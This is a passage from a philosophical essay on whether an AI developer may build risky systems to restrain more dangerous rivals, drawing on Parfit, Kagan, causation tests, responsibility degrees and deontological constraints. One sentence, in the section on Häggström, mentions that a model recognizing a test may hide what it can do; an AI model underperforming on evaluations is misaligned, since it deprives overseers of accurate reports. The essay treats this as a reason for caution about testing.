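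Building might also not lower the risk for everyone. If the developer's system would most likely release a pathogen and the rival's would most likely start a war, people on a remote island might survive the war but not the pathogen. Building would raise their risk while lowering most other people's, so the islanders could object even on Frick's view.

Steuwer, in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, would judge an act before its outcome, but would discount people's complaints only for objective risk, not for mere ignorance. A coin still in the air has a real chance of landing either way, whereas a coin under someone's hand has already landed, even if nobody has looked. Much of the developer's 10% may reflect only ignorance, because it may already be settled whether its system has aims that will lead to disaster. If so, the developer can't discount people's complaints to a tenth just because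 it doesn't know. The same applies to the rival's system, so Steuwer's view doesn't obviously favor pausing.

Even if everyone would be safer, nobody has asked for their consent. A surgeon may operate without consent on an unconscious accident victim who would probably have agreed, but not on a patient who is able to answer, and the public is able to answer. It might also reject both of the options it has been given, because people who prefer a 15% risk to an 18% risk would presumably prefer the 4% risk left by a coordinated pause. A developer that asked for their consent would have to mention that option.

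Another objection is that most of the danger that makes building look attractive comes from other people's wrongdoing. If two companies both endanger everyone, each can say that its own work makes people safer from the other, and neither stops. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin doubts that the public would be calmed to hear that "other companies were already putting everyone's lives at risk". He offers no survey, and he is responding to the excuse that Anthropic's own contribution is relatively small. The argument from lower risk is stronger than that excuse, because it requires the developer to reduce the total risk. A bodyguard doesn't wrong a client just because the threat is somebody else's fault. But a developer that adds its own danger is like a bodyguard who carries a bomb, and he needs the client's permission, particularly if other guards could do the job without one.

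The client would also want to know who had estimated the risk from the bomb. All the figures in the developer's argument are its own, and building no longer lowers the total risk if the risk from its own system is three points higher than it thinks. In *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'*, Yoshua Bengio (2026) describes how judging the risks of one's own work can go wrong. His research on deep learning helped make today's systems possible, and for a long time he played down colleagues' warnings. He writes that he fell into "motivated reasoning", believing what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. His account is a good reason for people not to accept a risk on the developer's word, though it doesn't show that any company's estimate is wrong.

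### Whose beliefs the rule should use

Writers on AI safety argued in 2026 about whether a moral rule against building or supporting dangerous AI depends on what a person believes. *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs* argues that it does, so someone who works for a dangerous company breaks the rule only if they believe the company is dangerous. In a reply to a comment, the post's author says that a guest who smashes a glass on purpose breaks a house rule against intentionally destroying things, but a guest who drops one by accident does not. The post advises critics who think a developer's forecasts are wrong to say so, rather than accuse the developer of breaking a rule that binds only people who share the critics' forecasts.

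One commenter replied that "thou shalt not kill" is useful to a community because it is short and clear, and that exceptions for people's beliefs would spoil it. The post's author answered that nobody applies the commandment literally, since people drive cars knowing that driving sometimes kills. They take it to forbid murder, the author said, which is intentional and unjustified. But a rule that covered only intentional killing would excuse every AI developer, even those who put the risk of catastrophe at 50%, because none of them intends one.

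Another commenter argued that a rule has to bind people even when they believe it gives the wrong answer. Astral Codex Ten gives a reason for this in a discussion of assassination. A few brilliant forecasters might correctly see that killing a particular leader would do good, but far more people believe they are brilliant forecasters than are. A rule against assassination works only if all of them obey it, including those who are right. A developer confident that its work lowers the total risk from 18% to 15% is in much the same position.

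Making the rule depend on belief also has a perverse effect, because it can stop the developer that takes the danger more seriously. If two developers have equally dangerous systems and the limit is a 2% risk, one that believes its risk is 10% will stop, while one that believes its risk is 0.5% will carry on. A developer could even avoid having to stop by not looking for problems.

Most philosophers who study risk, including Huemer and Martin Smith, avoid this by tying probabilities to a person's evidence. If the evidence available to the complacent developer supports a figure of 10%, the 2% limit forbids that developer to build too, and its sincere belief affects only how much people should blame it. But the developer holds most of the evidence about its own system, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it has broken the rule.

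Häggström would therefore require developers to show convincingly, before releasing a system, that the risk is small. He doubts that current tests can show this. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will encounter, and a model that recognizes a test may hide what it can do. Testers also have to run the model before they know whether running it is safe.

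## Dividing responsibility among many developers

A developer can keep its own risk low and still be one of several companies that endanger the same people. Suppose five developers release AI systems on the same morning, and a flaw leads each system to release a pathogen that could kill most of humanity on its own. Each company can truthfully say that the same people would have died even if it had never built AI. If companies are responsible only for the difference they make, nobody is responsible for the deaths, which seems absurd.

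Kagan (2011) explains in *Do I Make a Difference?* that the puzzle is especially awkward for consequentialists. They condemn an act only for its results, and no single company's act changed the result, yet the acts seem wrong because of what they led to together. Someone who accepts a constraint against doing harm has less trouble, since an agent can cause a harm that would have happened anyway, as the assassin Sassan did. But that person still has to decide whether each company's conduct is less bad because four others did the same.

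### Three kinds of case

Causes can combine in different ways. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (Petersson, 2004) discusses two of Parfit's examples. In the first, a case of overdetermination, two people shoot a victim at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed. In the second, a case of pre-emption, one person does something that will soon kill the victim, but another person shoots the victim dead first. In a third kind of case, neither act is enough alone, as when it takes two people to push a boulder off a cliff. This case raises no puzzle, because either person could have prevented the harm by not pushing.

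The five flawed systems are a case of overdetermination. If one company's system kills everyone on Monday and a rival's would have done so on Friday, the first pre-empts the second. If one company's system designs the pathogen and another's runs the only laboratory that can make it, both systems are necessary for the catastrophe.

Pre-emption is more likely than exact overdetermination when the harm is extinction, since people can die only once and two systems would rarely kill everyone at the same moment. But the company whose system acts first usually makes some difference. Petersson describes David Lewis's suggestion that an act causes an event if, without the act, the event would not have happened in the same way or at the same time. If the rival's system would have killed everyone a year later, the first company has shortened eight billion lives by a year.

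### Acts that harm as part of a set

In 1984 Parfit argued that people go wrong by looking only at the effects of single acts. He proposed finding the smallest set of acts for which the victim would not have been harmed if nobody had done any of them. An act can be wrong because it belongs to such a set, even if it harms nobody by itself. The two shooters' acts form such a set, and so do the five companies' releases.

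On this view, it matters what each developer would have done if the others had held back. Suppose four developers would build regardless and a fifth builds only because they do. If the four had stopped, the fifth would have too, so the smallest set contains only the four. A developer that sincerely offers a conditional pause could use this as a defence. But if every developer builds only because at least one other does, any four of them could have prevented the catastrophe by stopping. There are then five equally small sets, and the principle doesn't determine which one counts.

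Petersson doubts that the set of acts does the harm. He thinks each act is wrong because of its own tendency to cause the harmful event, which is also why it belongs in the set.

Parfit later gave up the appeal to sets, writing in an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), that "the mistake was mine". He distinguished what would be right if a person knew all the facts from what is right on the evidence they have. In fact, neither shooter shortened the victim's life. But if neither knew about the other, each had good reason to think he was killing someone, so both acted wrongly in the sense that matters for blame. The case is harder when each shooter is certain that the other will fire. If they had agreed to shoot, Parfit thought the agreement was wrong because each made the other more likely to go through with it. If they had no agreement, he thought their blame would depend on why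 they fired.

No AI developer is certain that a rival's system will kill everyone, so developers are not in that difficult case. Each has reason to expect that its own system adds to the danger, and on Parfit's later view this is enough to judge the decision to build without referring to the group.

Parfit also considered people who can't improve the outcome unless others act too. If trying has no downside, he thought they should try whenever there is any chance that enough others will do the same. If trying alone makes things worse, they face a coordination problem, and each has to predict what the others will do. The standing example is of this second kind, since pausing alone raises the total risk but a coordinated pause lowers it. Venkatesh, in *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature of Persons*, thinks pre-emption reveals a similar tension between two utilitarian aims, making a difference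 and achieving the best outcome, and proposes a "collectivist" utilitarianism in response.

### The legal test for multiple causes

Courts often ask whether a harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. That test fails if two people light separate fires that merge and burn down a house either fire would have destroyed, because neither person counts as a cause. The legal scholar Richard Wright developed an idea of Hart and Honoré's into a broader test called NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set"). Under this test, an act contributed to a harm if some set of conditions that actually existed was enough to produce the harm, but would not have been enough without that act.

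Under the test, the first fire is a cause. Together with oxygen, dry timber and a house still standing when the flames arrive, it is enough to destroy the house even without the second fire, and the other conditions alone would not be enough. The second fire is a cause by the same reasoning. If the first fire had burned the house down before the second arrived, the second would not be a cause, because the conditions it needs include a house still standing.

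The test also covers acts that were neither necessary nor sufficient. In a 1904 New York case, 26 mill owners each put a small amount of sewage into a creek, and together they made a property downstream unusable. No owner's share would have done this alone, and the creek would probably still have been foul without any one share. But each share belonged to some group of discharges that was only just large enough to foul the creek, so every owner contributed. In an insurance case quoted by Fenchurch Law, the UK Supreme Court similarly ruled that an insured event can be a cause of a loss even if it is "neither necessary nor sufficient" by itself.

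Suppose all five companies' AI systems compete for control of power grids, and any three would be enough to bring down civilization. No single system is necessary or sufficient for the collapse, but each belongs to several sufficient groups of three that would not be sufficient without it. Under the legal test, all five companies therefore contributed to the catastrophe.

Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, separates the question of who caused a harm from the questions of who is legally responsible and who finally pays. The test for causation has only two possible results, cause or not a cause, so it can't rank the five companies. Justice Everywhere's *Causation Doesn’t Come in Degrees* argues that no such test could rank them. On that view, anyone who thinks soldiers are more liable than civilians for an unjust war needs a reason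 other than how much each group contributed to it.

### A numerical degree of responsibility

Two computer scientists have nevertheless proposed a number. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, set an act's degree of responsibility for an outcome at

1 / (*k* + 1),

where *k* is the least number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that act. If an act is not a cause at all, its degree is zero. When a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter's vote was decisive, so *k* is 0 and each has a degree of 1. When the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each supporter has a degree of 1/6.

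If five AI systems act at once and each is enough to cause the catastrophe, four would have to drop out before the outcome depended on the fifth. Each developer therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1/5. In the power grid case, only two would have to drop out, so each developer has a degree of 1/3, and the five degrees add up to more than 1.

With two developers, the results are as follows.

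| How the two systems combine | Could one developer have prevented the catastrophe by staying out? | Causes under the legal test | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each is enough, and both act at once | No | Both | 1/2 each |
| Each would be enough, but one acts first | No | Only the first | 1/2 or 1 for the first, 0 for the second |
| Neither is enough without the other | Yes, either could | Both | 1 each |

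The first system's degree in the middle row depends on which changes we may imagine. It is 1 if we can suppose that the second system would somehow have failed to act, and 1/2 if we have to remove the second developer from the scenario.

Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name, since the number measures how close an act came to being decisive, so it can be useful even if causation has no degrees. But it is a crude guide to blame. The only voter for a candidate who wins 1–0 has a degree of 1, and so does each voter for a candidate who wins 100–99, though voters in the larger election could reasonably feel less responsible. The measure also leaves out intentions and alternatives. Chockler and Halpern say that nobody doubts President Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima, but that judging his decision also requires considering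 his alternatives. Likewise, a degree of 1/5 isn't enough to judge whether a developer was wrong to build.

*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, a later review (Halpern, 2014), also takes into account what is normal or typical, which is known to affect what people call a cause. In an industry where every company builds AI, one more release may seem normal. That may explain why people overlook the release, but it doesn't excuse it.

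### Taking part in a joint project

In his 2000 book *Complicity*, the philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally do their part in it, whatever difference that part makes. His main example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden. So many aircraft took part that one crew more or less would have changed very little, but every airman knowingly joined the raid.

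Kutz's account suits the staff of a single company better than five competitors, because rival developers don't have a shared plan and each would be glad to see the others fail. They could come to share a plan, for instance by agreeing to lobby together against safety laws so that they can all keep building.

Elizabeth Kahn considers foreseeable harms that arise from many uncoordinated acts, which is closer to the position of rival developers. She argues that people have duties of restraint, which require them to avoid the kinds of acts likely to combine with others to cause serious harm in the immediate future. They also have "collectivization duties" to help bring about institutions that can prevent such harm reliably and fairly. A developer would have a collectivization duty to work for a binding limit on the whole industry, even if stopping alone would achieve little.

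### Five developers with a 10% risk each

Before a catastrophe happens, nobody knows how many systems will fail. Suppose each of five developers builds a system with an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that none does is 0.9⁵, or 59.0%, so the total risk is 41.0%. If one developer withdraws and the others carry on as before, the total risk falls to 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34.4%.

This gives three different figures for one developer's part in the danger.

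- Its own system has a 10% chance of being dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe.
- An equal share of the total is 41.0 divided by 5, or 8.2 percentage points.
- Its withdrawal lowers the total by 6.6 points.

Withdrawing lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 6.6 points, not the full 10, because it helps only if the developer's system would have failed and the other four would have worked (0.1 × 0.9⁴). The remaining 3.4 points are cases in which at least one other system would have caused a catastrophe anyway.

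A developer that wants to know how much safer the world would be if it stopped should use the 6.6-point figure. Parfit's 1988 draft gives the general rule that when an act's own effect differs from the average, we should count the act's own effect. Suppose the developer could either withdraw or stay and pay for inspections of its rivals that would lower the total risk by 7 points. If it went by its equal share of 8.2 points, it would withdraw. But withdrawing would lower the risk by only 6.6 points, so the inspections would do more good.

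The 6.6 figure leaves out rivals' reactions to the withdrawal, though rivals do react in the standing example. A developer has to include any such reaction, and any effect of being replaced by someone worse, before relying on the figure.

The equal share is more useful for dividing costs, such as payments into a common compensation fund. It also matches Chockler and Halpern's "degree of blame", the degree of responsibility that someone should expect to have, given what they know before acting. In their example, only one marksman in a firing squad of ten has live bullets and nobody knows which one, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10. If several developers' systems failed at once, those developers would have equal degrees of responsibility, so each developer's expected degree here is also 8.2%.

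A rule against causing catastrophe has to be applied to the 10% chance that a developer's system would kill everyone if no other system did so first. The developer could object that the chance of its system actually killing everyone is only 8.2%, if the five systems would fail at random times and the first failure would kill everyone. But the other 1.8 percentage points are cases in which somebody else's system kills everyone first, and the developer deserves no credit for that. Parfit similarly thinks that two would-be murderers are equally guilty if one of them fails through luck.

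The results also depend on whether the systems would fail for related reasons.

| How the risks are related | Total risk | Reduction if one withdraws | Equal share | Own system's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most one system can fail | 50% | 10 points | 10 points | 10% |
| Independent | 41.0% | 6.6 points | 8.2 points | 10% |
| All fail together or none does | 10% | 0 points | 2 points | 10% |

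The standing example assumed the first row, so it needed only one figure for the developer's own system. Real developers probably fall between the last two rows, because they use similar training methods and may all overlook the same flaw. The closer they are to the last row, the less one company achieves by stopping unless the others stop too.

Even when the developers' risks are independent, each withdrawal lowers the total risk by more than the one before. The first lowers it by 6.6 percentage points, the second by 7.3, the third by 8.1, the fourth by 9 and the last by 10. A developer that persuades others to withdraw too should count their reductions as well as its own.

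### Whether blame shrinks as developers multiply

If five developers each have a fifth of the responsibility for a catastrophe, fifty would each have a fiftieth. A company could then reduce its responsibility by encouraging more competitors to enter a dangerous field, which can't be right.

This objection succeeds only if there is a fixed amount of blame to divide. Parfit denied that there is, and pointed out that his two murderers don't each deserve half the blame of a murderer who acts alone. How much blame someone deserves depends on what they did, what they knew and how they were connected to the harm. None of that changes if somebody else was just as reckless. Compensation is different, because a victim has a fixed loss to recover. Even so, Chockler and Halpern note that American courts may order one wrongdoer to pay for the whole loss if the other has no money.

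Another of Parfit's cases helps to show why a developer's responsibility doesn't depend on whether other people also contribute to the risk. A torturer's nephew is about to press a button that will slightly increase the pain of many victims, on machines already half primed by either other torturers or a flash of lightning. Parfit thought pressing the button was equally wrong in both cases. Similarly, if the other 34.4% risk of catastrophe came from asteroids instead of rivals, nobody would say that the developer bore only a fifth of the responsibility for what its own system did.

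One company can do less good by withdrawing when many others are also building. If fifty developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 99.5%, and one withdrawal lowers it by less than 0.06 percentage points. The reduction is this small because the other developers already make a catastrophe so likely. But with eight billion lives at stake, withdrawing would still prevent about 4.6 million expected deaths, so the small difference is no reason to ignore the choice. Each system also still has a 10% chance of being dangerous enough to kill everyone.

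*Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects* (Spiekermann, 2014) uses the phrase "many hands" for harms such as those from plastic bags and car journeys, where each act on its own is almost or entirely harmless. AI differs from most such problems because only a few companies can build the most advanced systems, and any one of those systems might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

### What employees and suppliers inherit

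An employee can't find their part by dividing the company's figures by the number of staff. With a thousand employees, an equal share of the company's 6.6 points would be 0.0066 points. But if one engineer's departure would cut the risk from the company's system from 10% to 9.9%, the total risk would fall by about 0.066 points, ten times the equal share. If the company immediately hired someone just as good, the total might not fall at all.

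Kutz would say that the engineer is accountable for what the company does even then, because the engineer knowingly takes part in its central project. This seems right, but participation alone doesn't determine how much blame a person deserves. A cook in the company canteen also helps the company run, but the engineer understands more about the danger, works directly on the system that creates it and may be able to change how the company builds it. An employee who works only on safety also takes part, though their work may lower the risk.

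In *The social creation of morality and complicity in collective harms*, Garrath Williams (2018) explains why "just doing my job" is sometimes a good answer. Decent organizations divide up responsibilities, and people support a worthwhile purpose by doing their part. But if others in the organization betray that purpose, doing the same work can make people complicit. An AI company that hired people to build AI safely and then ignored its own safety tests would put its staff in this position. Williams thinks that breaking with one's role, as a whistle-blower does, may then be the best a person can do, although they may suffer personally and regret being disloyal to colleagues.

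Suppliers usually don't share a developer's project, so Kutz's account applies to them less clearly, and their responsibility depends largely on what they know about how customers will use their products. But a supplier can reduce the risk more than any single developer can. If all five developers need chips that only one company can make, that company could remove the whole 41.0% risk by refusing to sell to them, while a developer that withdrew would remove 6.6 percentage points. If a competitor could fill every order, refusing would not reduce the risk. An irreplaceable supplier could also sell only to developers that meet the same safety conditions.

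## Ranking the two catastrophes from different standpoints

A developer that knows how much of the danger comes from its own system must still decide whether to give that danger more weight than an equal danger from a rival. Governments, bystanders and potential victims must decide whether to weigh it as the developer does.

### Rankings that depend on who is judging

Thomas Nagel proposed that a reason is agent-relative if the general principle behind it has to refer back to the person who has the reason, and agent-neutral otherwise. "Keep your own system from causing a catastrophe" is therefore an agent-relative principle, while "prevent AI catastrophes" is agent-neutral.

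Relative reasons are not matters of opinion. Everyone can agree that parents have a special reason to feed their own children, even though other people don't have that reason.

In 1982 the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen applied a similar idea to the value of outcomes. He argued that how bad an outcome is may depend on the evaluator's position, including their part in causing it. A driver who has run over a child may be right to think that death worse than any other on the roads that day, even though a stranger may also be right to think them all equally bad. Similarly, a developer could accept that a rival's catastrophe would be just as bad for the world and still have reason to rank its own as worse.

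If Sen is right, philosophers can restate a constraint as a ranking. For example, they can replace a ban on killing by giving each person the aim of minimizing their own killings and ranking it above minimizing killings in general. This is known as consequentializing, and James Dreier has argued that it can work for any moral theory. Portmore's *Consequentializing Constraints* contrasts it with treating a constraint as an outright restriction on what people may do in pursuit of their aims. Only under the restated version could a person's other legitimate aims, in principle, affect whether breaking the constraint is permissible.

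The restated version runs into a problem when an agent can prevent its own later catastrophes by causing one now. Suppose a company can keep two of its own dangerous systems from running next year only by running an equally dangerous one today. If it aims only to minimize the catastrophes it causes, it should run today's system, but most people who accept a constraint would say it isn't allowed to. The ranking can match their view only if it refers to the present moment as well as to the agent, so that the company aims not to cause a catastrophe now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy casts doubt on whether this still judges acts by their results, since the only way to promote an act right now is to perform it. The aim is also open to Persson's charge of moral self-indulgence.

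### Breaking a constraint to prevent more breaches

In the early 1980s Samuel Scheffler pressed a question that philosophers now call the paradox of deontology. *Paradox of Deontology* (Hurley, 2013) illustrates it with a person who could violate one victim to prevent two other people from violating two other victims in the same way. Most people think violating the one victim would be wrong. But if such violations are bad enough to forbid, it is hard to see why anyone should accept two of them to avoid committing one.

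In a doctoral thesis, Bruns (2021) distinguishes several versions of the puzzle by whether they are about people's concerns, goals or preferences, or about the value of outcomes. The two best-known replies address different versions.

In his 1974 reply, Robert Nozick rejected a "utilitarianism of rights", which would tell people to minimize the total number of violations. In his view, rights limit how people may pursue their goals and are not a goal to maximize. His reason was that each person has only one life, and someone sacrificed for others gets nothing back for it. But the two other victims also have only one life each, and they get nothing back either.

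Frances Kamm replies with an argument about value. If it were permissible to kill one person to stop two murders, everyone, including the two who were saved, would be the kind of being that others may kill for a good enough purpose. Because killing the one is impermissible, everyone has a higher status, which she calls inviolability. Murder victims keep that status because their murderers act wrongly. Shelly Kagan answered that permission to kill the one would give everyone a different valuable status, that of being worth saving even at such a cost. Kamm's defenders then have to explain why being inviolable is better than being "saveable".

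Other philosophers deny that wrongs to different people add up at all, since nobody suffers the total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that, on that reasoning, harms to different people wouldn't add up either. There would then be no reason against turning a runaway trolley away from one worker and towards five.

### When both options endanger the same people

The paradox usually involves harming some people to protect others, but in the standing example building and pausing endanger the same people. This weakens several of the replies. Nozick's point about separate lives has little force when the people who bear the developer's risk are also the ones protected from its rival. Denying that harms add up doesn't help justify a pause, because each person, considered alone, is in more danger if the developer pauses. The appeal to inviolability is weakened less, because people could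 still object that nobody asked for their consent.

Whether a constraint applies at all depends on what it forbids. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes four main versions.

| What the constraint forbids | Does it apply to building? |
|---|---|
| Intending harm, as an end or a means | No, because the developer doesn't want a catastrophe |
| Causing harm | Yes, if the developer's system goes wrong |
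| Causing harm that one also intends | No |
| Using people as a means without their consent | No, because nobody's death helps to restrain the rival |

Only the constraint against causing harm clearly applies. Someone who believes in one of the other three constraints can still condemn a reckless developer, but mainly because of the likely results, and in this example building is likely to have better results than pausing. People who invoke "deontology" against AI companies therefore need to say which constraint they mean.

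Philosophers who focus on whether someone causes harm often make an exception for hastening a death that is about to happen anyway. For example, if a falling climber is dragging a rescuer down too, the rescuer may cut the rope. A developer could use this exception if a rival were certain to kill everyone, but not if the chance were 18%, because most people would probably have lived.

### The break-even weight

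Let *w* be the number of times worse a self-caused catastrophe counts than one that a rival causes. In the standing example, building scores 10*w* + 5 and pausing scores 18, and the lower score is better. They tie when

10*w* + 5 = 18, so *w* = 1.3.

If the developer counts its own catastrophe as 1.2 times as bad as a rival's, building scores 17 and is still the better choice. If it counts its own as twice as bad, building scores 25 and pausing is better. The break-even weight is the rival risk that building prevents divided by the risk building creates, or (*s* − *r*)/*b* in the earlier notation.

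| Assumption | Risk that building creates | Rival risk that building prevents | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing example | 10 points | 13 points | 1.3 |
| A pause encourages a rival to push ahead | 10 points | 17 points | 1.7 |
| A pause persuades one rival to slow | 10 points | 9 points | 0.9 |
| The developer makes its own system safer | 2 points | 13 points | 6.5 |

In the third row the weight is below 1, so pausing is better even for a developer that counts both catastrophes equally.

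A weight of 1.3 is low by ordinary moral standards. Someone who thinks it is wrong to kill one person to prevent five murders must give a killing of their own at least five times the weight of a murder by someone else, if a number can express their view at all. At *w* = 5, building scores 55 and pausing still scores 18. Yet the same person could accept building if the developer's own risk were 2%, since building would then score 15.

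These sums assume that a pause merely allows the rival's catastrophe. If the pause would take away a protection, the 13 extra points of rival risk may deserve extra weight too. If they count *v* times, building scores 10*w* + 5 and pausing scores 13*v* + 5, so the two tie when *w*/*v* = 1.3. If pausing counts as doing harm as much as building does, *w* equals *v* and building is better, just as it is without any weights. When *w* is only somewhat larger than *v*, the scores can be very close. For example, if *w* is 2 and *v* is 1.5, building scores 25 and pausing 24.5, which makes pausing slightly better.

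### What a weight gets wrong about constraints

Giving extra weight to harm that a developer causes makes a catastrophe it causes a worse outcome than the same catastrophe caused by a rival, at least from the developer's standpoint. Quinn, who thinks only that doing harm needs a stronger justification than allowing it, would reject that description.

Using a single weight also means treating the difference between doing and allowing as equally important in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Kagan asks why moral factors should combine by addition rather than by multiplication or in some other way. Multiplying by *w* is no easier to defend than adding. The difference between doing and allowing might matter a great deal when one person dies for others, and much less when the same people bear the risk and get the protection, so the figure of five from the murder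 case may be far too high for the developer.

Weights also have odd effects on safety work. Suppose *w* is 2, and the developer can fund work that cuts either its own risk by 1 percentage point or its rivals' risk by 1.9 points. Under this weighting, it should choose the first, although the second would prevent 72 million more expected deaths. Few people who accept a constraint against causing catastrophe think it requires this choice. They think the constraint limits what the developer may do to people, not which dangers it should help reduce.

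The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described rules that give people a reason to act and also require them to disregard some of the reasons against it, rather than weigh them. A judge who excludes an illegally obtained confession, for example, leaves it out of her decision entirely. If the rule against causing catastrophe works like that, the developer should leave the 13 points out of its decision, however large that figure is. Someone would still have to explain why a company would be morally required to ignore a danger to everyone.

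### Thresholds for ratios and for total lives

Threshold deontologists let large enough numbers override a constraint, but they can compare deaths prevented with deaths caused by ratio or by difference. With eight billion people at risk, building causes 800 million expected deaths and prevents 1.04 billion. The ratio is only 1.3, but the difference is 240 million lives, which exceeds most proposed thresholds.

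Each measure gives strange results by itself. If a constraint can be broken whenever doing so would save a million lives on balance, it permits killing 100 million people to save 101 million. It also permits the developer to build if building would lower the total risk by just an eightieth of a percentage point. If breaking the constraint must instead save a thousand people for each one it kills, nothing could justify killing more than about eight million people, because there are only eight billion to save. Killing one billion people to save the other seven billion would be forbidden.

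The ratio seems the better guide for the developer, since higher stakes raise both the harm the developer risks and the harm it averts. Someone who thinks a ratio of five to one doesn't justify killing can't easily say that 1.3 to one does. A defender of building could reply that ratios matter less when the same people are at risk either way, and could set a lower threshold for such cases.

Larry Alexander has raised a problem for any threshold. If the number of people in danger is one short of it, someone could pull another person into danger and then be permitted to save them all by killing an innocent. An AI company could do something similar. If the required ratio were two, building would have to prevent 20 points of rival risk instead of 13. The company could reach that figure by making its rivals more dangerous without it there to restrain them, for example by selling them technology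 that only its own staff know how to control. Doing this can't give it permission to build.

Threshold deontologists also disagree about whether causing a catastrophe still counts for more than allowing one once the stakes pass the threshold. Suppose building at full speed carries a 10% risk of catastrophe from the developer's own system and a 5% risk from rivals, while building more slowly carries risks of 4% and 12%. If only results matter past the threshold, the developer should build at full speed, because the total risk is 15% instead of 16%. If its own catastrophes still count double, it should build slowly, because the weighted total is 20 instead of 25.

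A threshold can limit permissions as well as constraints. People may usually decline to make large sacrifices for strangers, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this permission might end when the consequences are bad enough. So even if a pause would only allow harm, a developer can't assume that allowing 240 million expected deaths is permissible.

### A government as the judge

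Some legal scholars think the difference between doing and allowing harm doesn't apply to governments. Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule imagine that each execution would deter 18 murders. They argue that a state which knows this and refuses to execute anyone is as involved in those murders as it would be in an execution.

Adam Hosein replies in *Doing, Allowing, and the State* that the murderers choose to kill, so the state merely fails to prevent those murders, even if a different policy would have stopped them.

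Sunstein and Stephen Holmes had also pointed out that a state must spend money and employ people just to avoid doing harm, for example by monitoring prison guards. Hosein accepts this but thinks their argument confuses acting with doing harm. A state may have to act to avoid doing harm, like the driver of the skidding car.

On his view, how a government should count the two catastrophes depends on its part in each.

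- If it runs the AI project itself, it is in the developer's position, and the 10 points are harm that it might do.
- If it merely leaves a private company free to build, it allows that company's catastrophe just as it allows a foreign rival's. It then has no reason of this kind to give either one extra weight, so it should prefer the lower total.
- If it deliberately supplies the company with money or computing power, it may share responsibility for the result. Hosein's example of a state that does so is Sudan, which armed the Janjaweed militia for its raids in Darfur.

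The case of a government that orders a pause is more complicated. In an example from Hosein, someone ties your hands just as an attacker comes at you with a baseball bat, and whoever tied them shares responsibility for your broken legs. A government might seem to do the same when it bans people from using force to protect themselves. Hosein answers that such a ban wrongs nobody if the government imposes it fairly and it makes each person safer. The same defence could work for a pause that covered every developer the government could reach and lowered the total risk. It fails if the pause stops only the most careful developer and the risk rises from 15% to 18%.

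A government also has a special duty to protect its citizens. Hosein argues that this duty strengthens the reasons for pausing as well as those for building. A bodyguard fails in his duty if he lets someone punch his client, and also if he punches the client himself. Hosein borrows a case from Michael Moore in which a father poisons his son for the insurance money, and the mother, who has the antidote, withholds it for the same reason. Both owe the boy protection, but the father still seems worse. Hosein relies on ordinary judgments about small cases, and a critic could doubt whether such judgments are a good guide for officials with millions of lives to protect.

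### Whether anyone else should want the constraint kept

A potential victim should prefer the lower risk, whichever company it comes from, but could still have a complaint against the developer if its system killed her. Similarly, a hostage can hope that the police storm the building and still have a complaint if an officer shoots her by mistake.

A bystander who accepts the figures but believes it would be wrong for the developer to build faces the same question of whether to hope for a pause. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell calls the two possible answers quiet and robust deontology. On the quiet view, the constraint against building gives a reason only to the developer, so the bystander should hope that it does wrong and builds. On the robust view, everyone has reason to want the constraint kept, so she should hope for a pause even though it leaves her in more danger.

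Dougherty (2011), in *Agent-neutral deontology*, shows how the robust view could work. Suppose the mafia will kill two strangers unless you kill a third. Most deontologists would tell each person to ensure that *she* doesn't kill to prevent more killings, but Dougherty suggests telling each person to ensure that *nobody* does. A bystander should then oppose your killing the third stranger, and stop you if she can. Because everyone shares this aim, the rule no longer looks like a concern for keeping one's own hands clean. Kieran Setiya also thinks that if you shouldn't harm one person to benefit others, you generally shouldn't want anyone else to do so. Cox and Hammerton (2021), in *Setiya on consequentialism and constraints*, argue that his account misses some features of constraints.

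Chappell rejects constraints but finds the quiet view the stranger of the two. In *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* (2021), he imagines a man on a footbridge who could push someone into the path of a trolley to save five people. A quiet deontologist called Ard shouts at him to push. When the man tells Ard to do it himself, Ard refuses because pushing would be wrong. The AI equivalent is a campaigner who tells a company that it must not build and is privately relieved when it does.

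One reader offered Ard a better defence. If the man rightly refuses to push, Ard can be upset about the deaths without being upset with him. If murderers cause the deaths instead of a trolley, Ard can blame the murderers. Chappell conceded that Ard could reply this way. Likewise, a bystander could be glad that a developer had done the right thing by pausing, and appalled that its rivals were still reckless.

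Chappell's *The Cost of Constraints* (2021) argues against the robust view with a case in which five murderers are each about to kill someone, and a sixth person could stop them all by killing somebody else. Robust deontologists must prefer the five murders to the one killing. But suppose the sixth person kills and the plan fails, so that six people die. Everyone should think this far worse than if the plan had worked, because five more people are dead. Yet it is no worse than six ordinary murders, which are only one murder worse than five. The robust view therefore implies that failure is worse than success by less than one murder, which is too little to account for the five extra deaths.

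The same argument works with the developer's figures. If it builds and fails to restrain its rival, the total risk is 28%, which is 13 points worse than building and restraining the rival, and 10 points worse than pausing. A bystander who prefers pausing to building and restraining the rival must therefore think that 10 points of risk from the developer matter more than 13 from the rival. This means counting a catastrophe caused by the developer more than 1.3 times as heavily as one caused by the rival. The murder case requires a larger difference in weight, but here the bystander has no special connection to either company, and either catastrophe would kill the same people.

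Setiya's defence is that once people can be saved from death only by a wrongful killing, "the damage has been done", and another killing can only make things worse. Chappell objects that this implies it hardly matters whether the people in danger survive. The defence is also harder to apply to the developer, because a pause still leaves an 82% chance that no catastrophe happens.

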